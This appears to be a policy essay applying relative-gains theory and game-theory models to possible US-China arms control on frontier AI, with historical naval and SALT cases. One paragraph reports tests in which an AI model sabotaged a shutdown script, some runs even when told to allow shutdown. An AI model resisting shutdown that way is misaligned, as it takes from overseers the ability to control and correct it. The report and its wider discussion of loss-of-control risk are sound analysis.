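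The ratio also exaggerates how unequal the bargain was, because it compares the sizes of the fleets, not what each country gained from the treaty. The United States had a much larger economy and was already building a fleet that Japan could not match. Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with far less than 60%, so it may have gained relative to the United States.

Many Japanese naval officers nevertheless resented the ratio. In the London treaty of 1930, Japan obtained close to 70% in some classes of warship but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Nationalists attacked Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi for signing it, and one of them shot him that November. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the army and navy gained influence over policy. Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three main navies, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which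 expired at the end of 1936.

Grieco's theory explains the resentment but not why Japan signed and stayed for more than a decade. Powell's argument explains Japan's behaviour better, because a limit on warships mattered more to a government that expected to use force in China and perhaps to fight the United States over it. Leaving did not improve Japan's relative position for long, though. In July 1940, the US Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70%.

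### Unequal ceilings in SALT I

Fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States accepted lower missile limits than the Soviet Union in the interim agreement of May 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The agreement allowed the United States 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. Including missiles on submarines, the totals were 1,710 and 2,358.

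American negotiators had good reasons to accept this. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. The Soviet Union was building launchers quickly, while the United States had no plans to add any during the agreement's five years. The freeze therefore stopped the Soviet lead in launchers from growing, and the United States gave up little in return.

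Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal numbers. In September 1972, the Senate voted 56 to 35 for an amendment asking the president to seek a permanent treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept that figure and would have lowered it to 2,250.

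The ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers was the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 to reach it and the United States about 30. President Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved it.

The episode suggests that politicians often judge a treaty by the numbers in it, which are easier to compare than each side's gains. But the demand for equality did not prevent agreement in 1972, and it gave the negotiators a simple rule for the next treaty.

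### What have tests of the theory found?

Almost everyone expects relative gains to matter in arms control between enemies. Grieco chose a harder test, trade between the United States and the European Community, which were rich, democratic allies. If governments worried about relative gains even there, the theory would look strong. The test covered six codes on non-tariff trade barriers that governments had negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s.

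The study notes on Knowt report that between 1980 and 1987 cooperation was good on customs valuation, where the Community was satisfied with its share of the gains. Cooperation was poor on technical standards, government purchasing and subsidies, where the Community thought the United States would gain more. The theory that governments mainly fear cheating fit these results less well. For example, it predicts that frequent meetings help, but some of the committees that met most often achieved the least.

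This is useful evidence, but it comes from one set of negotiations. According to the notes, the Community also received more information and contracts than it gave under the codes on standards and purchasing. If so, its officials were either mistaken about who was gaining more or worried about what deeper cooperation would bring. Some of them may also have wanted to protect their own industries and used unequal gains as a respectable excuse.

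Grieco cites studies of other cases in his notes. Britain, France, Ireland and Italy objected in the 1970s that a planned monetary union placed too much of the burden on them and gave West Germany too much of the benefit, and the plan failed. Norway became more willing to join a Nordic trade arrangement as it grew more confident of getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden.

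But governments evidently do not refuse every exchange that strengthens a rival. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914, although each was helping a military rival grow richer. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until 1941. Governments may allow such trade because they expect to buy the goods elsewhere, doubt that war will come, or listen to exporters at home.

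The evidence supports a modest version of Grieco's theory. Governments notice who gains more and sometimes reject or weaken a deal because of it, but this concern varies too much to be a general law. Powell and Jervis offer plausible reasons for the variation, but these reasons are hard to test when officials can misjudge both the military balance and their rival's intentions.

### Safer and still unwilling

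Concern about relative gains limits the argument that a state can gain autonomy by binding itself. In the earlier example of two risky programmes, a common cap cut each state's yearly risk from 4% to 1%, which was worth $300 billion a year to each. If State A gives up capability worth $280 billion and State B gives up $260 billion, A gains a net $20 billion and B a net $40 billion. A then refuses if its *k* is above 1, even though the treaty would remove three-quarters of the danger it faces.

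Whether A is making a mistake depends on what B could do with its extra $20 billion. If B could use it to coerce or defeat A, A's control over its own future might fall even as the risk of catastrophe fell, and the autonomy argument would have to include both effects. If B could do very little with it, A would be giving up real control because it feared a gap that did not threaten it.

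## Do relative gains outweigh shared danger in the AI race?

A lead in frontier AI would help one state at the other's expense, while a catastrophe would hurt both. A state that fears its rival's lead has a reason to race, but it also has a reason to hold back if it fears a catastrophe. A simple model can show when one fear outweighs the other, although nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

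### A model of the race

Suppose two states each choose between racing towards more powerful AI and restraint. A state gains *v* if it leads and loses *v* if it trails. If both choose restraint, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to end up ahead. Each state loses *D* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*₁ if one state races and *p*₂ if both do.

A state that races alone gains *v* unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is

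(1 − *p*₁)*v* − *p*₁*D*.

The state that held back loses *v* instead of gaining it, so it expects

−(1 − *p*₁)*v* − *p*₁*D*.

If both race, the chances of leading and of being led cancel out, and each state expects −*p*₂*D*.

Now suppose that a state is sure its rival will hold back. Holding back too gives it 0, so it does at least as well by restraint if

0 ≥ (1 − *p*₁)*v* − *p*₁*D*.

Moving the terms in *p*₁ to the left gives *p*₁(*v* + *D*) ≥ *v*, or

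*p*₁ ≥ *v*/(*v* + *D*).

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as leading is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The table gives a state's payoffs on either side of the 10% threshold, with *v* = 1 and *D* = 9.

| Outcome | *p*₁ = 5%, *p*₂ = 6% | *p*₁ = 20%, *p*₂ = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
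| Both race | −0.54 | −2.25 |
| The state restrains alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At the lower risks, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 0.50 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −0.54 rather than −1.40 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states end up with −0.54 although both would get 0 if neither raced. At the higher risks, a state prefers to match its rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt.

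In the stag hunt, let *q* be the state's confidence that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is worth −2.60(1 − *q*), and racing is worth −*q* − 2.25(1 − *q*). Restraint is at least as good as racing when *q* ≥ 0.35(1 − *q*), or when *q* is at least 0.35/1.35, about 26%.

This figure depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds. If only the first powerful system matters, a second racer adds no danger, so *p*₂ is also 20% and the required confidence rises to 44%. If each programme has an independent 20% risk, *p*₂ is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Each state would then get −3.24 from a joint race, which is worse than the −2.60 it gets by holding back alone, so it should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

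### Adding concern about relative gains

A lead opens a gap of 2*v* between the two states, because one gains *v* and the other loses *v*. A catastrophe that costs both of them *D* opens no gap. Under Grieco's formula, a state with sensitivity *k* therefore values leading at (1 + 2*k*)*v*, while its fear of a catastrophe stays the same. The threshold becomes

(1 + 2*k*)*v* / ((1 + 2*k*)*v* + *D*).

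If *D* is nine times *v*, a *k* of 0.5 raises the threshold from 10% to 18%, and a *k* of 1 raises it to 25%. In the second case, a 20% risk no longer makes restraint worthwhile, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that cared only about the gap would race at any risk short of certain catastrophe.

So relative gains can outweigh even a large shared danger. But they can't do so at every level of risk unless a government puts no weight on its own survival.

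### The argument that restraint is rational

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require the technology to bring a sudden leap in military power and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first.

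They argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give a few people at home enough power to overcome the courts, Congress and the rest of the government. In the model, war and loss of control raise the chance of a catastrophe, and the threat to democracy makes leading the race less valuable to Americans.

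Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-ninth chance, or about 11%, that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman infer that the states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

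However, the paper reaches a very different answer in another example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It races because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would do the same.

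The two examples differ mainly in how much a state fears its rival leading. Suppose the model sets the cost of a rival's lead at 9*v*, the same as a catastrophe. The 10% threshold does not change, because it compares racing alone with joint restraint, and the rival leads in neither case. But at risks of 20% and 25%, restraining alone is worth −9 and a joint race −5.25, so the required confidence rises from 26% to 79%. This is a problem for the claim that weak verification would be enough, because Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at its rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome.

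Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the model, this is true above the threshold if each state has enough confidence in the other, and false below it. In *Fortune* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the race to a stag hunt in which the "stag" is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Preventing such mistakes is easier to accept than a limit on capability, because neither state gains from them.

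### The argument against signing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would want an AI treaty for two reasons. First, it would cheat. American law would make American companies comply, more or less, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about but lacked the will to punish, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. Second, China is behind in AI models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

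They also think it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that can be counted. One model can help a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector counting equipment would see no change. They propose instead that the United States move as quickly as possible while it and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and skilled workers. They cite estimates that control over these inputs will lose half its strength in five to ten years, and believe good policy could make it ten.

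The prediction that China would cheat fits the model if Chinese leaders see a low risk. At a *p*₁ of 5%, racing alone while the United States complies brings 0.50, which is better than joint restraint. At 20% it brings −1.00, so cheating would harm China too. Dodge and Hochberg never estimate the chance of a catastrophe, although they do report worrying evidence. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that would have shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop the technology from spreading. But an American system could have the same fault, and building it faster would leave less time to find out. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this evidence and the argument about verification.)

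The R Street Institute, an American think tank, favours talks with China but opposes any binding agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before a summit between Trump and Xi, describes two ways a treaty can fail. Japan openly left the Washington Naval Treaty and built as it liked, after the other parties had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street sees both dangers in AI, which has no equivalent of naval tonnage that inspectors could measure. The institute recommends crisis channels and voluntary norms, on the model of the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

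The Soviet case is the more serious warning, because Japan left publicly and the other navies had time to respond. But the biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet violation is strong evidence against trusting an unverified promise and much weaker evidence against trusting a verified one. The United States had also renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it gave up little by joining. It would lose far more under a limit on AI if China cheated.

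*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI badly. In one of the papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute this to two features of AI: its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and it is deeply built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors could visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but to check what an AI model is for, they might need to see its algorithms, training data and users, and so learn military and commercial secrets.

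One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would require military AI to differ visibly from civilian AI, for example by running on separate hardware or carrying a technical marker. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The distinction could make military competition easier to observe, but it would not limit how powerful the systems became, so it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of them.

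Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that even nuclear treaties are failing. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, partly because of American concern about China's nuclear build-up, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement. According to the paper, a return to the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work among three nuclear peers, and narrower measures where AI and nuclear weapons meet are more promising. These might build confidence, but a state that has promised to keep AI out of its nuclear command, for example, can still race to build the most powerful model.

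### How large is the danger?

The two camps start from different estimates of the risk. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that a race fast enough to bring a decisive advantage is also the kind most likely to end in disaster. Dodge and Hochberg worry mainly about what China would do with superior AI. If *p*₁ is 2% and *D* is nine times *v*, Dodge and Hochberg are right that each state is tempted to race. If *p*₁ is 30%, a state that cheats can expect to lose more than it gains, even if its cheating succeeds completely.

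Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is at or above the threshold when *D* is nine times *v*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number but thinks the risk probably isn't negligible. All three know the technology well, but their estimates are judgements rather than calculations, and they are still building it.

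There is better evidence that a close race adds risk. In another of the RAND papers, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. That is a reason to set *p*₂ well above *p*₁. Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race, because a long period in which neither state knows how far the other has got could lead to a war by miscalculation. But her argument is about war between states. It gives little reassurance to someone who fears that developers will lose control of their systems, because a faster race would give developers less time to prevent that.

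### Would a lead last?

The value of leading depends on how far ahead a state can get and for how long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

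The gap looks much smaller on other measures. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University found the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

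These figures are compatible because the percentage compares scores, while the number of months is how long the follower takes to match the leader's score. Near the top of a scale, closing a gap of a few points can take months.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3's cyber skills significantly below those of the newest leading models. Cyber skills probably matter more to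 military planners than a general ranking does. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a possible gap of up to nine months, with export controls among the causes.

A lead of several months therefore seems a fair estimate. Its value depends partly on what a state could do before its rival caught up. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial time gap between the major powers' breakthroughs, and think uncertainty about the size of a lead would discourage a state from trying to exploit it. If a short lead halved *v*, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%. But if AI began to improve itself quickly, a seven-month lead could be much more valuable than it is today.

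In a paper for RAND, Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would be decisive, because AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or stop them from reaching their targets. A first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from other networks, or hide weapons in new places. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against an American invasion. If Fearon is right, *v* is much smaller than advocates of a race assume, and so is the fear of falling behind. Fearon offers no considered view on loss of control, so his argument lowers the threshold but doesn't show whether the actual risk exceeds it.

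A state that is ahead also has less reason to accept joint restraint. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning if both states race. At risks of 5% and 6%, the race is worth about 0.02 to it, slightly more than joint restraint. At 20% and 25%, it still prefers joint restraint, but it must be 44% confident that China will hold back, instead of 26%. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It argues that a truce preserves the existing balance of power, and so makes more sense the closer the race is.

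A truce might disadvantage China by preserving an American lead. If that made joint restraint worth 0.5*v* to the United States and −0.5*v* to China, the American threshold would fall to 5% and the Chinese threshold would rise to 15%. At a risk of 10%, the United States would want to keep the agreement and China would want to break it. This supports Salib's view that China will not accept permanent second place. It also gives Dodge and Hochberg a better reason than Chinese dishonesty to expect cheating, and one that negotiators could address.

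China's current position also depends partly on American work. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One method is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish abilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources.

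If Chinese developers progressed at half their present speed without new American models to learn from, they would take 14 months to close a seven-month gap. A violation of the limit would still be dangerous, but the United States would have longer to notice it. This weakens the claim that slowing the leader automatically helps the follower, since the follower would also have less to copy.

### Do leaders share the estimate?

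Restraint can fail even if the danger is real, because each government acts on its own estimate of that danger. Suppose American leaders put the risks at 5% and 6%, and Chinese leaders put them at 20% and 25%. The United States then expects to do better by racing, whatever China does. China anticipates this and races too, because it values a joint race at −2.25 and restraining alone at −2.60. One sceptical government can thus start a race that the other considers much more dangerous. *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a student essay that received an honourable mention, similarly argues that the benefits and harms states perceive determine which game they are in.

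Washington has sent mixed signals. Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" in 2025, but a year later Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the administration had narrowed the government's AI safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, areas where people recognise that catastrophic harm might occur. Xi has also mentioned the danger of losing control. This suggests that both governments take the risk somewhat seriously, but not that either puts it above the threshold, since a leader can worry about a 3% risk and still prefer to race.

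Leaders also have to estimate what a lead in AI would bring. Karl Mueller, in another RAND paper, points out that they act on what they believe about AI, whatever its real powers, and advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate AI's military potential. Although warnings about AI's dangers may encourage restraint, boasting about the advantages of a lead makes it harder. Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An official in Beijing who takes that seriously will worry more about falling behind, and so demand more certainty before agreeing to hold back.

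### Could each side see a violation?

The sceptics' arguments about verification are strongest against a ban on military AI. An inspector cannot easily tell whether a data centre is being used to plan deliveries or air strikes, and no government would willingly show a rival enough to find out. A cap on training compute avoids much of this problem, because a run above the cap is a violation whatever the model is for. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites could see, unless developers learn to spread training over many sites or use much less compute.

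The sceptics also disagree among themselves about chips. Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories, while Dodge and Hochberg want to use such choke points against China. If the United States and its allies can control advanced chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors should be able to count many of them under a treaty. Smuggling that made counting hopeless would also weaken denial. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that partial denial still helps, whereas a partly effective treaty may restrain the United States and leave China free. This is a fair point, but its importance depends on how confident each side needs to be that the other is complying.

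Wagman holds that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Imperfect inspections can sometimes provide it. Suppose that American officials think there is only a 10% chance that China will comply, and that inspectors would catch 80% of violations in time and never accuse an innocent state. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to

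0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20),

or about 36%. At risks of 20% and 25%, this is more than the 26% the United States needs. If it feared being led as much as a catastrophe, it would need 79%, and the inspectors would have to catch about 97% of violations. At risks of 5% and 6%, no level of confidence would be enough, because the United States would do better to race even if it were certain that China was complying.

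## What terms could the United States and China accept?

The United States and China would sign a treaty only if both liked its terms, even if inspections were perfect. China is unlikely to accept a limit that leaves it permanently in second place, and the United States is unlikely to accept one that gives away its lead. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had promised to limit its own systems.

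### What the two governments have agreed

President Biden and Xi Jinping took the first step in Lima in November 2024. They agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, after China had reportedly resisted nuclear talks for months (GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). The agreement required little of the United States, because the Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for itself a month earlier.

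Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which ones, answered "standard guardrails" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)). The governments then agreed to hold an official dialogue. Its first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

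That month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree on the substance: a dialogue about risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November.

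The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was more guarded, replying that China respected the American wording and that the parties could keep discussing the matter. This disagreement could cause trouble in a treaty, because the term has no settled meaning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft uses "superintelligence" for AI that could destroy humanity, while the White House uses the term for AI in general. Depending on the definition, a promise about superintelligence might cover every chatbot or no existing system.

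Before the September summit, each side suspected that warnings about AI's dangers were a trick. Trump called fears of existential risk a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that the rhetoric has since cooled.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

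On 20 November Bessent announced another agreement, this one on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes it in two ways. The first involves humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second requires only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", so a general could order an attack and leave drones to choose every target.

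The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not a joint agreement, and does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

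The November round therefore produced few known results. Trump spoke of guardrails without defining them, Bessent described a military understanding on television, and Xi repeated a general principle. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text, a set of shared test methods, or a report of their experts' discussions.

### Obligations and declarations

Both governments describe the relationship they want as reciprocal. The White House titled its September fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list of outcomes describes a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)). But almost none of what they have agreed on AI is reciprocal in Keohane's specific sense, where each side's performance depends on the other's.

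| Step | Kind of commitment | What each state must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Parallel declaration | Keep a human in the decision, whatever the other does |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Joint undertaking | Attend meetings, with no stated duty to disclose anything |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Joint undertaking that could become reciprocal | Maintain a channel, with no published rule on when to use it |
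| Human role in military operations, November 2026 | Parallel declaration, which only the American side has described | Keep a human involved in at least the major decisions |

The incident channel is the most promising of these steps. Each government will probably report its own companies' failures only if the other does too, because such failures are embarrassing. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or how much either side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

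In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI agreement could similarly name a trigger, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment, and set a deadline for reporting it.

The American position also leaves more room for such agreements than its language about sovereignty suggests. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails with Xi. The two positions are consistent if the main objection is to an international body with authority over American companies, because a deal between two governments need not create such a body.

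### Safety in parallel

One response to this record is to stop looking for binding terms. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that mutually binding agreements with effective enforcement are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan is a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

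The two countries could still help each other by sharing ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also make models more capable, so Sheehan would share only what improves safety much more than capability. He says Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt, for example, a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. In return, the United States might learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing, without copying its controls on speech.

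Each side would also learn from the talks how well the other understands the danger. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can't simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. A government's experts may understand a danger while its leaders decide to race.

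This approach avoids almost all of the sovereignty objection. It gives no outside body authority, leaves both states as free to act as before, and doesn't fix their relative positions. It also needs no inspections. But it produces only the safety measures that each state would take anyway.

Sharing methods can enlarge that set of measures. In the earlier example of two risky programmes, State B would cut its own risk without a treaty if this meant giving up less than $250 billion a year of AI capability. Suppose it would have to give up $280 billion a year using its own methods, but $240 billion using State A's. State A can then get State B to act by sharing its methods.

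But safer AI can also make racing more attractive. In the race model, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as leading is good, racing alone is worthwhile when its risk is below 10%. Suppose the risk is 12% if one state races and 15% if both do. Better safety methods that cut both figures by a quarter bring them to 9% and about 11%. If the two states were going to race anyway, each is better off, because its expected loss falls from 1.35 to about 1.0 times the value of leading. But if they had been holding back, each now has a reason to start, because the 9% risk of racing alone is below the threshold. This supports combining shared safety methods with a limit. It does not justify keeping the methods secret, since it is far from clear that the two countries are holding back now.

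### Equal ceilings

A binding limit has to treat the gap between the leader and the follower in some way. Suppose that the leader's largest training run uses 100 units of computing power and the follower's uses 40. (These numbers are invented, as are the limits below.)

| Terms | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Follower as a share of leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ceiling of 150 | 150 | 150 | 100% |
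| Fixed ratio of 5 to 2, with the leader at 150 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Both may double each year | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Leader may grow by 50% a year, follower may double | 338 | 320 | 95% |

If each state uses its full allowance, as the table assumes, an equal ceiling removes the lead in training runs, provided that it leaves the follower room to grow. If the ceiling were 40 instead of 150, the follower would give up nothing immediately, while the leader would have to cut its largest runs by 60%.

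China should find equal ceilings the easiest terms to accept. They fit Ma's principle of sovereign equality and address the Chinese fear that rules will preserve American dominance. But they heighten the concerns of American officials who fear losing a lead. A fixed ceiling in the treaty's text also meets the authority objection in both countries, since no agency has to set it.

A ceiling on each training run would equalise the most powerful models the two countries could train, but the United States would keep some advantages. It has about five times China's capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could carry out about five times as many permitted runs, or serve many more users.

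Verification is simplest here because inspectors only have to check that no run has exceeded the limit, although hidden sites and runs split into smaller parts would still be a problem.

### Fixed ratios

A treaty could instead preserve the leader's position by setting a ratio, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships. The United States might accept a ratio of five to two in total computing power, because this would answer its rivalry objection by removing the fear that China was catching up. Since the ratio would keep China behind, Chinese officials would probably see it as a formal declaration of second place, which would strengthen their own rivalry objection.

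A ratio of chip stocks also needs more intrusive verification than an equal ceiling on training runs. If the leader may have 5 million chips and the follower 2 million, a hidden stock of 500,000 raises the follower from 40% to 50% of the leader's level, even if it never trains a forbidden model. Inspectors would therefore have to account for all the chips in both countries. The two countries would also have to agree how many old chips equal a new one, a problem the naval negotiators could partly avoid by counting tons.

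The ratio could change over time, perhaps starting at five to two and reaching parity after ten years. China would then have a reason to comply while it waited, and the United States would keep its lead while the danger was least understood. But the United States might leave just before parity, and China would have to allow for that from the start. A rule requiring plenty of notice before a state leaves could help.

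A ratio between the two countries' chips would not produce the same ratio in AI ability, since one country may have better algorithms. This could make the terms easier for China to accept if it expects its researchers to keep making better use of fewer chips, but American officials would then feel less protected by the ratio.

### Limits on the rate of progress

A limit on growth lets both states keep improving their systems, so it restricts their freedom of action less than a ceiling that freezes those systems. It could cap the yearly increase in the size of training runs, or impose a waiting period between models, as Amodei proposes for companies. If the treaty sets the schedule, no outside body has to approve each new model.

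Equal growth rates favour the leader, even though they sound neutral. If both states double the size of their training runs each year, the follower stays at 40% of the leader's level. Slower growth also lengthens the lead in time. A follower at 40 units needs about eight months to reach 100 if runs quadruple each year, but about 16 months if they double. A Chinese official could fairly complain that an equal slowdown had doubled the American lead in months.

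The leader would have more time to use its advantage, though its proportional advantage would not have grown. Whether this matters depends on what a state could do with a lead of that size. China has a strong reason to refuse if eight extra months would let the United States develop a way to disable Chinese nuclear weapons, but the extra months are much less threatening if a system 2.5 times larger gives no such power.

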